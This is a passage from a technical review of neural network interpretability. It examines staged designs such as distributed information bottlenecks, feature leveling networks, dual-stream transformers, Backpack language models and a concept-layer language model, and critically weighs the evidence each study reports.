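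Finer concepts can also fail to cover new cases. In the robot experiments, the true rule distinguished only pointy from flat feet, but the simulated annotators listed the six foot subtypes in the training pictures. Four other subtypes appeared on 40% of the test robots. Every foot concept was false for these robots, so correcting the concepts could not show whether their feet were pointy. After people had corrected all the concepts, the plain model classified 77% of robots with unfamiliar feet correctly and 92% of the others. With the broad concept, these figures were 91% and 93%.

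A hierarchy that kept "pointy" above its subtypes could avoid this failure if the label predictor received the broad score as well as the finer ones. None of the four designs that Skirzyński and colleagues tested was hierarchical. A hierarchy would also need a rule for corrections. Marking "pointy square" as present implies that "pointy" is present too, so a person should not have to mark both.

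## Studies in which the embedding stage is fixed or kept separate for each input

Concept bottleneck models need people to choose and label the concepts, but the variables in a table already have names, such as the hour of the day or the air temperature. If a network encodes each variable separately, every part of the interface belongs to one named variable without any labeling. An embedding stage that mixes the variables may make the rest of the network harder to interpret.

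### One noisy channel for each variable

The distributed information bottleneck comes from research on combining signals from several sources, such as cameras that each compress their own video without knowing what the others have recorded. Murphy and Bassett (2022), in *The Distributed Information Bottleneck reveals the explanatory structure of complex systems*, adapted it to interpretation by treating each input variable as a source. A small network turns the value of variable $X_i$ into a Gaussian distribution and draws a message $U_i$ from it. A second network receives all the messages, written together as $U$, and predicts the target $Y$. Training minimises

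$$L = \beta \sum_i I(U_i;X_i) - I(U;Y)$$

This is the information bottleneck objective with a separate penalty for each variable, and β is the penalty per bit. In practice, training minimises the same kind of bound as in a VIB, with one KL penalty for each message.

Training starts with β close to zero, so the messages can carry almost anything. β then rises slowly until every message is pure noise. In principle, a variable keeps sending even a fraction of a bit only while each bit it sends adds at least β bits of information about the target. A single training run therefore produces a series of models that use less and less information, each with its own allocation of bits among the variables.

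Because the encoders are separate, each message can carry information about another encoder's variable only if the two variables are correlated. The wiring guarantees this however strong the penalty is, while the penalty makes the messages short. To find out what the wiring contributes, a researcher can keep the penalty but send the whole input through one channel. Murphy and Bassett (2024) made this comparison for an XOR gate in *Information decomposition in complex systems via machine learning*. The single channel can send one message for the inputs 01 and 10 and another for 00 and 11, which transmits the answer in 1 bit but does not show how the answer depends on the two inputs. Separate channels have to transmit both inputs in full, which takes 2 bits.

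The earlier study made the same comparison with a picture, training the network to predict the colour at each position in the *Mona Lisa*. With separate channels for the horizontal and vertical coordinates, the predicted picture broke up into coarser blocks as the penalty increased, and the network kept information about the vertical coordinate longer. With one channel for the whole position, the encoder could work out the colour before the bottleneck, so only the colours got worse. These comparisons vary the wiring but keep the same penalty, which few studies of staged networks do. But Murphy and Bassett judged the pictures by eye and did not test whether people understood one network better than the other.

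They also tried other ways to divide the position. Projecting it onto six axes produced diamond-shaped patches, and using its distances to four fixed points produced another kind of approximation. The painting was the same each time, so how the bits are allocated depends on how the designer splits the input as well as on the data.

### Predicting bicycle rentals from a few bits

Murphy and Bassett (2022), in *Interpretability with Full Complexity by Constraining Feature Information*, applied the method to ordinary tables of data. In one, the task is to predict the number of bicycles rented from 12 variables that describe the date, time and weather. To see what a message retains, they measured how much the message distributions for two values $a$ and $b$ overlap:

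$$BC(a,b) = \int \sqrt{p(u|a)\,p(u|b)}\;du$$

The second network cannot distinguish $a$ from $b$ if this coefficient is 1, and always can if it is 0. A 24-by-24 grid of coefficients shows which hours of the day the second network can distinguish.

| Total information | Distinctions available to the second network |
|---|---|
| 2 bits | Commuting times, the middle of the night and all other hours; roughly, hot from cold |
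| 4 bits | Also working days from other days, and morning from evening commuting |
| 8 to 16 bits | Nearly every hour; finer steps of temperature; winter from the warmer seasons |

With only 4 bits, the model predicted about as well as additive models, which use every variable in full but can only add up their separate effects. The additive models had a typical error of about 100 rentals. With the bottlenecks open, the error fell to 38.0, compared with 36.2 for the best ordinary network. An additive model that also allowed pairs of variables to interact reached 49.8. Accurate prediction here therefore depends heavily on combinations of variables, presumably because commuting hours are busy only on working days.

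The method was less successful on some other data. On one set of hospital records, its area under the ROC curve was 80.2%, compared with 81.7% for a neural additive model. The bit counts for the bicycle data are only upper limits, because they are sums of KL penalties. Murphy and Bassett's 2024 paper describes this penalty as a rather poor estimate of the mutual information.

### The second network stays opaque

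The grids show what information enters the second network but not how that network uses it. Murphy and Bassett write that they are "unable to say how this information was used for prediction", and describe this as a tradeoff for allowing a more complex model. For example, the grid for the two-bit model shows that it separates commuting times from the night, but not how many rentals it predicts for either, or whether that number depends on the temperature.

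The paper also warns against reading too much into the grids. A channel can use one bit to make many pairs of values partly distinguishable, though people tend to picture a bit as the answer to a yes-or-no question. For the days of the week, the network learned a soft grouping of this kind, with the clearest contrast between weekdays and weekends.

A tight bottleneck makes the second network easier to check. If the messages distinguish three groups of hours and two ranges of temperature, a person can try all six combinations and write down the predictions. At 20 bits there are about a million combinations, so this works only for the coarsest models.

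How predictive information grows can also give clues about the second network. Suppose the target is the XOR of three fair bits, and each channel flips its bit 10% of the time. The three messages then carry 0.53 bits each, or 1.59 bits in total, but together they provide only about 0.20 bits about the target. Slow early growth like this suggests that the variables matter only in combination. Murphy and Bassett saw this pattern in a small circuit of only XOR gates. In a larger circuit with ten inputs, the first input to receive information was the one that passed through the fewest gates on its way to the output. They checked the allocations against all 1,024 subsets of inputs and found that a single training run had identified most of the subsets that were the most informative for their size.

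Shapley values can also rank the variables, and they work with an undivided model. They score each variable by the average improvement from adding it to every possible set of the others. In six random circuits with three to six inputs, they ranked the inputs in the same order as the distributed bottleneck did. Logistic regression did much worse, capturing less than 0.2 bits about the output in four of the six. Unlike Shapley values, the staged design also shows which values of each variable the model distinguishes.

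### Small flows are easier to measure

The 2024 study also used the method on simulated glass, a disordered mass of small and large particles that rearrange suddenly under stress. The input was 100 measurements of how densely particles were packed at different distances from a central one. The network had to predict whether that region was about to rearrange, and guessing would be right half the time. For slowly cooled glass, the network reached 71.8% accuracy with 1 bit in total and 91.3% with 20 bits, which is about as good as a standard linear classifier using all 100 measurements in full.

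The single bit came mostly from two measurements, the densities of small and of large particles in the nearest sparsely filled ring. The encoder had learned a simple threshold for each. A physicist can read these thresholds directly and compare them with how the densities differ between regions that rearrange and regions that don't.

These bit counts are more reliable than most estimates of mutual information. The encoder's distributions have a known formula, so no additional network has to learn them. For $K$ samples, Murphy and Bassett could calculate a lower and an upper bound:

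$$\mathbb{E}\log_2\frac{p(u_i|x_i)}{\frac{1}{K}\sum_{j}p(u_i|x_j)} \;\le\; I(U;X) \;\le\; \mathbb{E}\log_2\frac{p(u_i|x_i)}{\frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{j\neq i}p(u_i|x_j)}$$

Here $i$ and $j$ index the samples sent through one channel. The two bounds differ only in whether the average in the denominator includes the sample's own term, $p(u_i|x_i)$. When a channel carries little information, the messages for different inputs overlap heavily, so all the terms are of similar size and leaving one out barely changes the average. When every input has its own distinct message, the sample's own term dominates the average. The lower bound, a version of InfoNCE, then reaches its maximum of $\log_2 K$, while the upper bound can grow without limit.

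Averaged over eight draws of 1,024 samples, the upper and lower bounds on the information were about 0.01 bits apart. In tests with known amounts of information, the bounds were tight below about 2 bits, even for small samples. A single channel carrying 20 bits would far exceed the 10-bit ceiling for 1,024 samples. Spreading the information over 100 channels, most of which carried 1 bit or less, avoids this problem.

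If two measurements are correlated, their messages may contain the same information, and the sum counts it twice. The messages' joint information about the glass may therefore be lower than the twenty-bit total.

### Sending simple variables straight to the last layer

Another design is meant to make the last layer interpretable by controlling its inputs. In *Not All Features Are Equal*, Lu and Yang (2019) argue that hidden layers are hard to interpret because they mix simple features with complex ones. Their toy task has three variables, with $x_1$ and $x_2$ between −2 and 2 and $x_3$ between 0 and 1. The label is 1 if $x_1x_2 > 0$ and $x_3 > 0.5$.

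The first two variables form an XOR pattern, because what matters is whether their signs agree, so no linear layer can use them directly. Suppose a hidden layer turns them into a feature $s$ that is 1 if the signs agree and 0 if they differ. The last layer then only has to check whether

$$s + 2x_3 > 2$$

This holds only when $s = 1$ and $x_3$ is above 0.5, so the third variable needs no hidden layer.

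Their network, which they call a feature leveling network, learns this separation with gates. Each number that arrives at hidden layer $k$ has a gate that is 1 if the number enters the layer and 0 if it skips ahead to the last one. With two hidden layers $f_1$ and $f_2$, the last layer receives

$$(1-z_1)\odot x, \qquad (1-z_2)\odot f_1(z_1\odot x), \qquad f_2\big(z_2\odot f_1(z_1\odot x)\big)$$

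where $z_1$ and $z_2$ are the lists of gates. The loss includes a charge for every gate set to 1, so the network is rewarded for sending numbers straight ahead. Counting gates has no useful gradient, and training uses a smooth approximation. On the toy task, the network sent $x_3$ directly to the last layer and stopped using its second hidden layer. In an ordinary network, $x_3$ was still recognisable after the first hidden layer but mixed with the other features in the second.

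Lu and Yang also tested the design on handwritten digits, California house prices, and small photographs of cats and deer. The last row of the table follows from the layer sizes they report.

| | Digits | House prices | Cats and deer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measure | Accuracy | Error (lower is better) | Area under ROC curve |
| Ordinary network | 98.4% | 0.529 | 0.855 |
| Feature leveling | 98.5% | 0.477 | 0.866 |
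| Raw inputs sent straight to last layer | 493 of 784 | 3 of 13 | 0 of 3,072 |
| Total inputs to last layer | 793 | 71 | 2,942 |

The separation did not reduce accuracy, although each result is a single number with no measure of variation between runs. A competing design that learns groups of interacting variables had a lower error on house prices, at 0.430.

Readability improves more for a raw variable that skips the hidden layers than it does in the distributed bottleneck. The variable affects the score only through its weight, so a person can state its whole effect in one number. The last layer's other inputs are outputs of hidden units and have no names. Their level shows how many layers it took to compute them, but not what they represent. On the photographs, every pixel went through a hidden layer, so none of the last layer's nearly 3,000 inputs was a raw variable.

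The levels can also mislead. An input not needed in the hidden layers goes to the last layer even if it is useless, so the 493 pixels in the digit network probably include many from the blank margins. The design also combines extra connections with a penalty on the gates. The comparisons do not include a network with the same connections and no penalty, so they do not show whether the connections alone separate the features.

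### An embedding that hides a known formula

The clearest evidence that an embedding stage can make a network less readable comes from networks that compute a known formula. Adler, Alistarh and Shavit (2025), in *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation*, trained small networks on true-or-false inputs. One network had 16 inputs, 16 hidden neurons and one output. Its formula grouped the inputs into eight pairs and was true if both inputs in at least one pair were true.

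Without an embedding, a person can find the pairs in the first layer's weights. Two inputs from the same pair, such as $x_3$ and $x_{11}$, had positive weights on the same six neurons. Each of these neurons has a negative bias and computes roughly

$$\text{ReLU}(x_3 + x_{11} - b)$$

so it responds strongly only if both inputs are true. Adler and colleagues call the shared set of neurons a code. One neuron can belong to several codes, and the fourth neuron in the list for $x_3$ and $x_{11}$, like the others, is hard to interpret by itself. But the codes overlap little. Two inputs from different pairs, $x_3$ and $x_4$, shared only two neurons among those that count towards a true answer, and other neurons pushed the output towards false.

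Reading the weights this way does not require knowing the formula. For each input, a simple program found the other input with the most similar weights, ignoring signs. It recovered almost every pair whenever the network had enough training data to learn the formula well.

The researchers then put a fixed embedding matrix $C_0$ in front of the first layer's weights $W_1$, so that the network received mixtures of the inputs. One embedding was a random symmetric matrix. Another was a Hadamard matrix, whose entries are all 1 or −1 and whose rows are at right angles to each other. For four inputs, one such matrix is

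$$H = \begin{pmatrix}1&1&1&1\\1&-1&1&-1\\1&1&-1&-1\\1&-1&-1&1\end{pmatrix}$$

Suppose a neuron has to add the first two inputs. Its weights $w$ must then satisfy $wH = (1,1,0,0)$, which gives $w = (0.5, 0, 0.5, 0)$. Someone who read these weights as applying to the original inputs would wrongly conclude that the neuron adds the first and third inputs.

The trained networks had the same problem on a larger scale. With either embedding, the first layer's weights looked random. Nothing nonlinear happens between the embedding and these weights, however, so

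$$W_1(C_0x) = (W_1C_0)\,x$$

and the product $W_1C_0$ contains the weights that apply to the original inputs. When Adler and colleagues computed it, the codes reappeared. In the Hadamard network, the largest raw weights of neuron 3 were in columns 2 and 15. The product showed that the neuron belonged to the codes for two pairs, $x_2$ with $x_{12}$ and $x_0$ with $x_9$, so input 15 was not involved.

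The comparison varies only the embedding, and an embedding made the network harder to understand by inspecting individual weights. A linear probe would not have revealed this difficulty, because it can undo the Hadamard matrix. For two inputs $a$ and $b$, the embedded vector is $(a+b,\ a-b)$.

The side-by-side pictures cover one formula, and the researchers judged them by eye. Their other experiments provide broader support. Most of their counts of codes came from networks with a Hadamard embedding, which they removed by the same multiplication. Networks trained without an embedding gave similar results.

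### Beyond small and tabular problems

Each method shows a different part of the network. The distributed bottleneck shows which distinctions enter the network, feature leveling shows the effect of the variables that go straight to the last layer, and the codes show part of the calculation. All three depend on each input meaning something on its own. A single pixel rarely does, so we would learn little about what a network recognises in a photograph from a list of the bits taken from each pixel.

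The distributed bottleneck can handle some non-tabular inputs. In a second experiment on glass, Murphy and Bassett gave the network the positions and types of the 50 particles nearest the centre. One encoder processed every particle, and a transformer combined the resulting messages. A model that used 66 bits allocated the most information to particles in the sparse rings near the centre, and the messages contained almost nothing about direction. The method therefore works for a collection of similar objects and with a more complex second network, though that network remained as opaque as before.

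The largest test of whether the codes explain the output used a network with 128 input variables and 128 hidden neurons. It was trained to detect four true values in a row, using labels that showed only whether such a run existed. Adler and colleagues extracted a code for each possible position from the weights and used only these codes to interpret the hidden layer. This gave the wrong yes-or-no answer for about 7% of inputs, compared with about 1% for the network, and identified the exact positions for 82.6%. The codes therefore capture most of the calculation, though the network also uses information outside them.

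Deeper networks are harder to decode because, after the first hidden layer, a ReLU separates one weight matrix from the next, so multiplying the matrices no longer gives the network's calculation. Adler and colleagues propose decoding a deep network one layer at a time, using what they learn about each layer to undo the encoding of the next layer's input. They have no general method for this yet. One suggestion is to estimate the encoding with a sparse autoencoder, a separately trained network that rewrites activations as a few active features from a large dictionary.

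## Language models that keep token embeddings apart from later processing

A token usually means more by itself than a pixel does, so a language model seems well suited to a readable embedding stage. An ordinary transformer begins with one, a table that gives every token in the vocabulary its own vector. But later layers add their results to the same vector, which makes the embedding hard to distinguish from what they have added. Several recent designs keep the embedding separate from these later results.

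### The residual stream

The running total that a transformer keeps for each token is its residual stream. After $L$ layers it equals

$$x^{(L)} = x^{(0)} + \sum_{\ell} a^{(\ell)} + \sum_{\ell} m^{(\ell)}$$

where $x^{(0)}$ is the token's embedding, $a^{(\ell)}$ is the attention update in layer $\ell$, and $m^{(\ell)}$ is the update from the feed-forward layer, or MLP. A final step turns the total into a score for every possible next token. Someone who sees only the total can't tell which part came from where, just as the number 7 doesn't reveal whether it came from 3 + 4 or 5 + 2.

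Kerce and Fox (2026), in *The Dual-Stream Transformer*, blame this shared total for much of the difficulty of interpreting transformers. However, researchers can split an ordinary transformer's total into an attention part and a feed-forward part by recording each update as the network computes it. A staged design therefore has to restrict which layers can use which part, as well as keep the two parts separate.

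### One stream for attention and one for feed-forward layers

The Dual-Stream Transformer starts with the embedding in a token stream $x_t$ and zeros in a context stream $x_e$. Attention writes only to the first and feed-forward layers only to the second:

$$x_t^{(\ell+1)} = x_t^{(\ell)} + \text{Attn}\big(x_t^{(\ell)} + x_e^{(\ell)},\; x_t^{(\ell)}\big)$$

$$x_e^{(\ell+1)} = x_e^{(\ell)} + \text{FFN}\big(x_t^{(\ell+1)} + x_e^{(\ell)}\big)$$

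These formulas leave out a rescaling step before each operation. Attention compares a query from one position with a key from another to set a weight for each earlier token, then adds up those tokens' value vectors in proportion to the weights. It takes two arguments because queries and keys come from the sum of both streams, while values come from the token stream alone.

The separation of streams restricts the computation only through the values. If the values were also computed from the sum of the two streams, keeping the streams separate would not change what the model computes. Because they aren't, attention can't copy a feed-forward layer's result to another position, though that result can still affect the attention weights.

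In a stricter variant, the token stream stays frozen at the original embedding and all updates go to the context stream:

$$x_e^{(\ell+1)} = x_e^{(\ell)} + \text{Attn}\big(x_t^{(0)} + x_e^{(\ell)},\; x_t^{(0)}\big) + \text{FFN}(\cdot)$$

Attention can now carry only original token vectors between positions, so its weights directly show which source tokens contribute. The drawback is that attention and feed-forward outputs mix in the context stream again. The frozen stream is fully readable, but it contains only the input token at each position.

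### What the separation costs

Kerce and Fox trained small models, described as having 23 or 29 million parameters, on school materials. The table gives the models' log loss when predicting the next token in held-out text.

| Design | Validation loss | Change from single stream |
|---|---|---|
| Single stream | 2.58 | – |
| Two streams | 2.67 | +3.5% |
| Two streams, token stream frozen | 2.66 | +3.1% |

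A difference of 0.09 means the two-stream model gives the correct token about 9% less probability, on geometric average. The paper reports no repeated runs, so the 0.01 difference between the two-stream versions may be due to chance.

The paper describes the single-stream baseline in two ways. In one passage, every operation uses the sum of the streams, which makes the model an ordinary transformer. Elsewhere, the baseline has its "context stream disabled", which could mean that it loses the feed-forward results. The first description is more likely to be right, because a model without feed-forward layers is unlikely to have had the lowest loss of the three.

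A second restriction limits how attention heads mix their outputs. Heads are the parallel parts of an attention layer, each with its own weights and its own slice of the vector. Usually a dense matrix mixes their outputs. With Kronecker mixing, each head passes on a weighted sum of the heads' whole outputs, so a small table shows how strongly every head feeds every other. For eight heads and 512 dimensions, the table has 64 numbers, while the dense matrix has 262,144. Isolating the heads prevents any exchange between them at this step. Compared with dense mixing, Kronecker mixing in the attention layers raised the loss by 2.5%, and isolating the heads in both attention and feed-forward layers raised it by about 8%.

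Kerce and Fox recommend Kronecker mixing and report that it raises loss by 2.5%, but the baseline for that figure already has two streams. If the increases from adding the second stream and from Kronecker mixing multiply, the recommended design's loss is roughly 6% higher than an ordinary transformer's. This is only an estimate, since the two experiments used different vocabularies and training lengths. The paper also prints the mixing results twice with identical losses, once for the default model and once for the frozen variant.

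*The State-Prediction Separation Hypothesis* (Monea, Godey and colleagues, 2026) splits a transformer into two streams, one for predicting the next token and another for storing what later predictions will need. At 1.6 billion parameters, the model matched the loss of a standard transformer with 2.6 times fewer training tokens. This removes the objection that staging must make a model worse. But the hypothesis is about performance, and the result doesn't show that either stream is easier to interpret.

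### Removing a stream

To test whether the streams do different work, Kerce and Fox removed or replaced one of them in a trained model:

| Change | Validation loss | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.85 | – |
| Context stream set to zero | 3.12 | +9.5% |
| Token stream replaced with random token embeddings | 3.65 | +28% |
| Token stream set to zero | 3.89 | +36% |

The unaltered model has the same streams and mixing as the one with a loss of 2.67 above, and the paper doesn't explain the difference.

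Kerce and Fox write that replacing the token stream with random tokens hurts the model more than removing it, and they conclude that the model relies on meaningful structure in the stream. Their table shows the opposite. The table's percentages agree with its losses, so the mistake is probably in the text, although two rows could have been swapped. If the table is right, part of the damage from removal may come from giving the model an input of unfamiliar size, and the comparison doesn't support their conclusion about meaningful structure.

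The experiment shows that the model uses both streams and depends more on the token stream, but not what either stream contains. A useful control would be to subtract the recorded attention or feed-forward updates from an ordinary transformer, which might well have the same imbalance.

### Readability inferred from the wiring

Most of the evidence in *The Dual-Stream Transformer* concerns loss. The paper calls the increase in loss caused by its restrictions an "interpretability tax", but it measures this increase much more carefully than it measures interpretability. It doesn't probe either stream or test whether people can predict what a component does.

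Three measurements relate more closely to readability. The most striking compares the heads' average attention patterns. The average dissimilarity (one minus the cosine of the angle between two patterns) was 0.42 with four heads and 0.85 with sixteen. Heads that attend to different places may be easier to tell apart, but the comparison includes no ordinary transformer, and the function of a distinctive head can still be unclear.

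Another test multiplied the attention scores by 16 before the softmax, which forces each head to put nearly all its weight on one token. If a model still works, its attention may be a series of discrete choices that a person could follow. Loss rose by 16% with Kronecker mixing, 20% with dense mixing and 27% with isolated attention heads. Every design still worked, so the restrictions don't explain the robustness, and the design with isolated heads did worse than the dense one.

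In the third, one head in a model with isolated attention heads gave its highest weight to the correct earlier noun for 48.3% of pronouns. The dense baseline's figure was 25–30%, spread over several heads. A companion paper reports a less favourable baseline for the same kind of test.

Kerce and Fox describe their probing of heads as limited. They write that the design creates necessary conditions for interpretability, but that a sufficient understanding requires other methods. "Necessary" is too strong, because they also cite work that found interpretable circuits in standard transformers.

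### The Late Fusion Architecture

In the companion paper, *Interpretable-by-Design Transformers via Architectural Stream Independence*, Kerce and Fox (2026) trained four six-layer models on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories, varying one restriction at a time. Their main design, the Late Fusion Architecture, freezes the token stream and isolates the attention heads. The model adds the two streams before the output layer, but its attention and feed-forward layers also take that sum as input throughout.

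| Model | Token stream | Attention heads | Feed-forward layers | Parameters | Validation loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | not separate | mixed | mixed | 22.2M | 1.811 |
| D-Cas | frozen | mixed | mixed | 21.2M | 1.840 |
| Late Fusion | frozen | isolated | mixed | 18.5M | 1.906 |
| CFM | frozen | isolated | isolated | 13.4M | 2.102 |

"Frozen" here refers to the representation, since training still adjusts the embedding table end to end. The separation therefore comes from how the network is wired rather than from blocking gradients, although the paper sometimes describes gradients as blocked.

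D-Cas has the frozen stream without the isolated heads, a control that most studies of staged networks lack. Kerce and Fox conclude that D-Cas developed no specialised heads and that a frozen stream alone is insufficient. They don't report its scores, but their conclusion is more believable because it goes against their own title. As with Smooth InfoMax, the reported gain depends on a constraint added to the division.

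Their claim for Late Fusion is that different heads handle word order and meaning. They used sentences such as "Tim saw a key and a box. He used it", where the pronoun should refer to the tool, and swapped the nouns. A head's position dependence score is

$$\text{PDS} = \big|\,\overline{\alpha}_{\text{last}} - \overline{\alpha}_{\text{first}}\,\big|$$

where $\overline{\alpha}$ is the average attention from the pronoun to the correct noun when that noun comes last or first. A score above 0.075 marks what they call a recency head. In the final layer, the highest score was 0.276 for Late Fusion and 0.058 for the standard model, which they take as evidence that information about position survives separately to the end. But the standard model had a head with a score of 0.19 in its second layer, so the difference is largely one of location.

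The same holds for finding the right noun, where the best Late Fusion head succeeded in 48.3% of 29 cases and the best standard head in 46.9%. The paper's main comparison is between the five best Late Fusion heads and the heads with the same numbers in the standard model, which are less than 15% accurate. Head numbers don't correspond across separately trained networks, so this comparison exaggerates the gap. Late Fusion does have more heads above 30% accuracy, 12 compared with 7, and its best heads are concentrated in the fourth and fifth layers.

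A head is stable if it prefers the same noun in both orders. Averaged over only three pairs of sentences, 42% of the heads counted in Late Fusion were stable, compared with 19% in the standard model and 11% in CFM.

The evidence that separate heads handle position and meaning is weaker still. Late Fusion's best head for finding the right noun, which Kerce and Fox call position-invariant, has a position dependence score of 0.23, high enough to make it one of the seven recency heads. Two others on their list of six stable heads also exceed the threshold for recency heads. The two labels are compatible, because a head can prefer the key in both orders and still give it more weight in one, but they don't divide the heads into separate groups.

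This affects the main intervention, in which Kerce and Fox switched off the recency heads and measured how much more attention went to the tool than to the container. They report a small effect for Late Fusion, with a Cohen's $d$ (the change in the average divided by the spread of individual results) of −0.158. But Late Fusion's average preference for the tool was small to begin with, and it fell by 86%, from 0.0058 to 0.0008. In CFM, where $d$ was −0.672 and the paper describes the damage as catastrophic, the preference fell by 66%, from 0.0201 to 0.0068.

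CFM is also a strange choice for the "entangled" model in this comparison, because it has the same frozen token stream as Late Fusion and its channels are even more isolated from each other. The standard transformer had a $d$ of −0.298.

### Supervising every layer

Even when a person has identified a head's function, switching it off may do little, because other heads compensate. Kerce (2026), in *Engineering Verifiable Modularity in Transformers via Per-Layer Supervision*, gives the example of a head that seems critical for capitalisation. His remedy combines two streams with gates on the attention heads and an extra prediction loss at each layer. *The Dual-Stream Transformer* includes the loss as an option:

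$$L = L_{\text{final}} + \lambda \sum_{\ell} w_\ell\, L^{(\ell)}$$

Here $L^{(\ell)}$ is the error in predicting the next token when the model's output step acts directly on layer $\ell$, and $w_\ell$ is the layer's weight. The extra loss therefore trains every layer to predict well under the logit lens.

According to a summary on the website AI-Radar, switching off components in models trained this way had effects 5 to 23 times larger than in controls trained with the standard objective. If so, interventions on these models would be more informative, but the benefit would again come from an added objective rather than from the division into streams.

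A layer that predicts the next token well isn't necessarily easier to understand. As with the locally supervised image classifiers, the extra loss may make the answer form in an earlier layer, leaving fewer intermediate steps to inspect.

### Embeddings that contain no meaning

Keeping the embedding readable helps most if it contains the meaning a person wants to read. In *Emergent Semantics Beyond Token Embeddings*, Bochkov (2025) tested whether a model needs meaningful embeddings. He drew each token as an image, so "ing" became a picture of the three letters side by side, and shrank the image to a fixed size such as 32 by 32 pixels. He then used principal component analysis to turn the pixels into a vector, which he scaled to unit length. These vectors stayed fixed while the rest of the transformer learned.

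Tokens that look alike get similar vectors in this table, so "cat" should be closer to "cot" than to "kitten". Yet a model with 0.5 billion parameters that used these vectors had a loss curve nearly identical to that of a model with trainable embeddings. Since the input vectors encoded only the tokens' shapes, the later layers must have built whatever the model learned about meaning.

Bochkov makes a stronger claim from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning. The frozen model scored 22.29% and the trainable one 11.37%. He attributes the gap to interference between learning spelling and learning meaning in the same table. But both scores are below the 25% expected from guessing among MMLU's four options, so the gap is poor evidence of better reasoning. It may reflect how often each model produced a usable answer.

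The result is less surprising in terms of mutual information. As long as different tokens look different, a picture identifies its token, and a lookup table could then recover everything the vocabulary entry implies. A serial number would also work, and 16 bits are just enough to number the 65,536 tokens in Bochkov's smallest models. But the pictures lack usable information, since a linear probe would have difficulty using them to tell which tokens are animals or verbs.

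Some kinds of meaning can't be in a token's embedding, even after training. Griffiths and Musolesi (2026) point out in *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models* that the embedding table returns the same vectors for "the dog bit the child" and "the child bit the dog". Who bit whom depends on the whole sequence, so no single vector can encode it. They trained four small transformers to predict text, froze the layers, and trained a linear readout to find the words that answer questions such as "Who took a walk?"

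| Model size, without embeddings | Random layers | Trained layers, frozen | All layers retrained for the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4M | 24.2 | 36.4 | 44.6 |
| 3.2M | 25.3 | 39.6 | 53.3 |
| 18.9M | 25.5 | 43.6 | 63.8 |
| 56.7M | 26.1 | 44.7 | 65.8 |

The numbers are F1 scores, which measure the overlap between the predicted and correct words, with a maximum of 100. The trained layers consistently beat the random ones, so they had already learned something about these roles from predicting text. The token embeddings could still change in the first two conditions, so the comparison isn't a pure test of frozen representations. Griffiths and Musolesi also ran probes before the embeddings had changed and still found some information about roles. They report that larger models spread this information more widely across their units.

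A powerful enough later stage can build meaning from almost any input that identifies the tokens, so separating embeddings from later layers doesn't determine where meaning forms. A designer who wants the embedding stage to hold the meaning has to limit what the later stage can do.

### Backpack models put meaning in the embedding stage

Hewitt, Thickstun and colleagues (2023), in *Backpack Language Models*, impose such a limit. Their model learns several vectors for each word in the vocabulary, called sense vectors, which don't depend on context. The later stage can only choose how much of each to use. At position $i$, the representation is

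$$o_i = \sum_{j}\sum_{\ell=1}^{k} \alpha_{\ell ij}\, C(x_j)_\ell, \qquad \alpha_{\ell ij} \ge 0$$

where $j$ runs over the words so far, $C(x_j)_\ell$ is sense $\ell$ of word $x_j$, and $\alpha_{\ell ij}$ is its weight. The score for a possible next word $w$, with output vector $E_w$, is then

$$E_w^\top o_i = \sum_{j}\sum_{\ell} \alpha_{\ell ij}\, E_w^\top C(x_j)_\ell$$

Each sense therefore makes a fixed list of words more or less likely, and context only scales these effects. Suppose one sense of "cold" adds 2 points to "winter" and another adds 2 points to "fever". In a sentence about someone ill in bed, the weights might be 0.1 and 0.9, so "cold" would add 0.2 points to "winter" and 1.8 to "fever" through these senses. A person can calculate these contributions exactly, without training a probe.

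After training, different sense vectors encoded different aspects of a word. They outperformed the word embeddings of a 6-billion-parameter transformer on word similarity tests. Hewitt and colleagues also traced a source of gender bias to one sense vector and suppressed it throughout the model, and edited other sense vectors to steer text towards a topic. These interventions are stronger evidence than the similarity scores because they changed the output as expected from the interpretation of the vectors.

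A Backpack used moderately more parameters than GPT-2 small to reach the same loss (170 million versus 124 million). The part that computes the weights remains opaque. A person can see that the model heavily weighted the illness sense of "cold", but working out why takes the same tools as for an ordinary transformer. The sum also limits how words combine. The senses of "not" and "good" can't merge into a new vector, so the two words can interact only through the weights.

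*Character-level Chinese Backpack Language Models* (2023) applies the design to Chinese characters. This is a hard case for a weighted sum, because many Chinese words consist of several characters whose meanings don't simply add up to the meaning of the word.

### A released model with a concept layer

The largest test of a built-in readable interface is Steerling-8B, a diffusion language model from Guide Labs that learns to fill in masked tokens. Its interface is a layer of labeled concepts at the output end of the network, between the last transformer layer and the output step. Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026), which announced the release in February 2026, reports that the model was trained on 1.35 trillion tokens of text.

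People couldn't label that much text by hand. Guide Labs' *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, the technical report, describes a system that extracted hundreds of millions of free-form tags from documents, merged them into more than 33,000 concepts, and trained a model to label the rest. The concept layer then splits each final vector into known concepts, "unknown" concepts that the model discovers during training, and a remainder. In simplified notation, the score for token $y$ is

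$$W_y^\top h = \sum_i s_i\, W_y^\top e_i + W_y^\top u + W_y^\top r$$

with $s_i$ for the strength of known concept $i$, $e_i$ for its direction, $u$ for the unknown part and $r$ for the remainder. As in a Backpack, a person can see how many points each piece adds.

This decomposition is exact, as Guide Labs emphasises, but it would be just as exact for arbitrary directions, because the remainder makes up any difference. The important questions are how much of the score the known concepts supply and whether their labels are accurate. Guide Labs' *Steering Interpretable Language Models* overstates the layer's effect when it describes it as forcing every prediction through human-interpretable concepts, because the unknown concepts and the remainder also contribute to the score.

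Guide Labs claims that the concept layer has little effect on the model's size or performance. The layer takes up 4% of the parameters, and the model's average benchmark performance is within about 10% of open models of similar size trained with 2 to 16 times more compute. The benchmark comparison mixes the effect of the concept layer with differences in data and training. The scaling experiments are a better control because they compare two kinds of language model trained with and without concepts, over more than three orders of magnitude of compute. Guide Labs reports that the concept layer caused a small offset in scaling that stayed constant as the models grew.

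It also reports that larger models predicted concepts more accurately, separated known from unknown concepts more cleanly and sent less of the prediction through the remainder. This is encouraging, but the models were trained to predict concepts. A high score therefore partly reflects successful training and partly reflects agreement with the model that supplied most of the labels.

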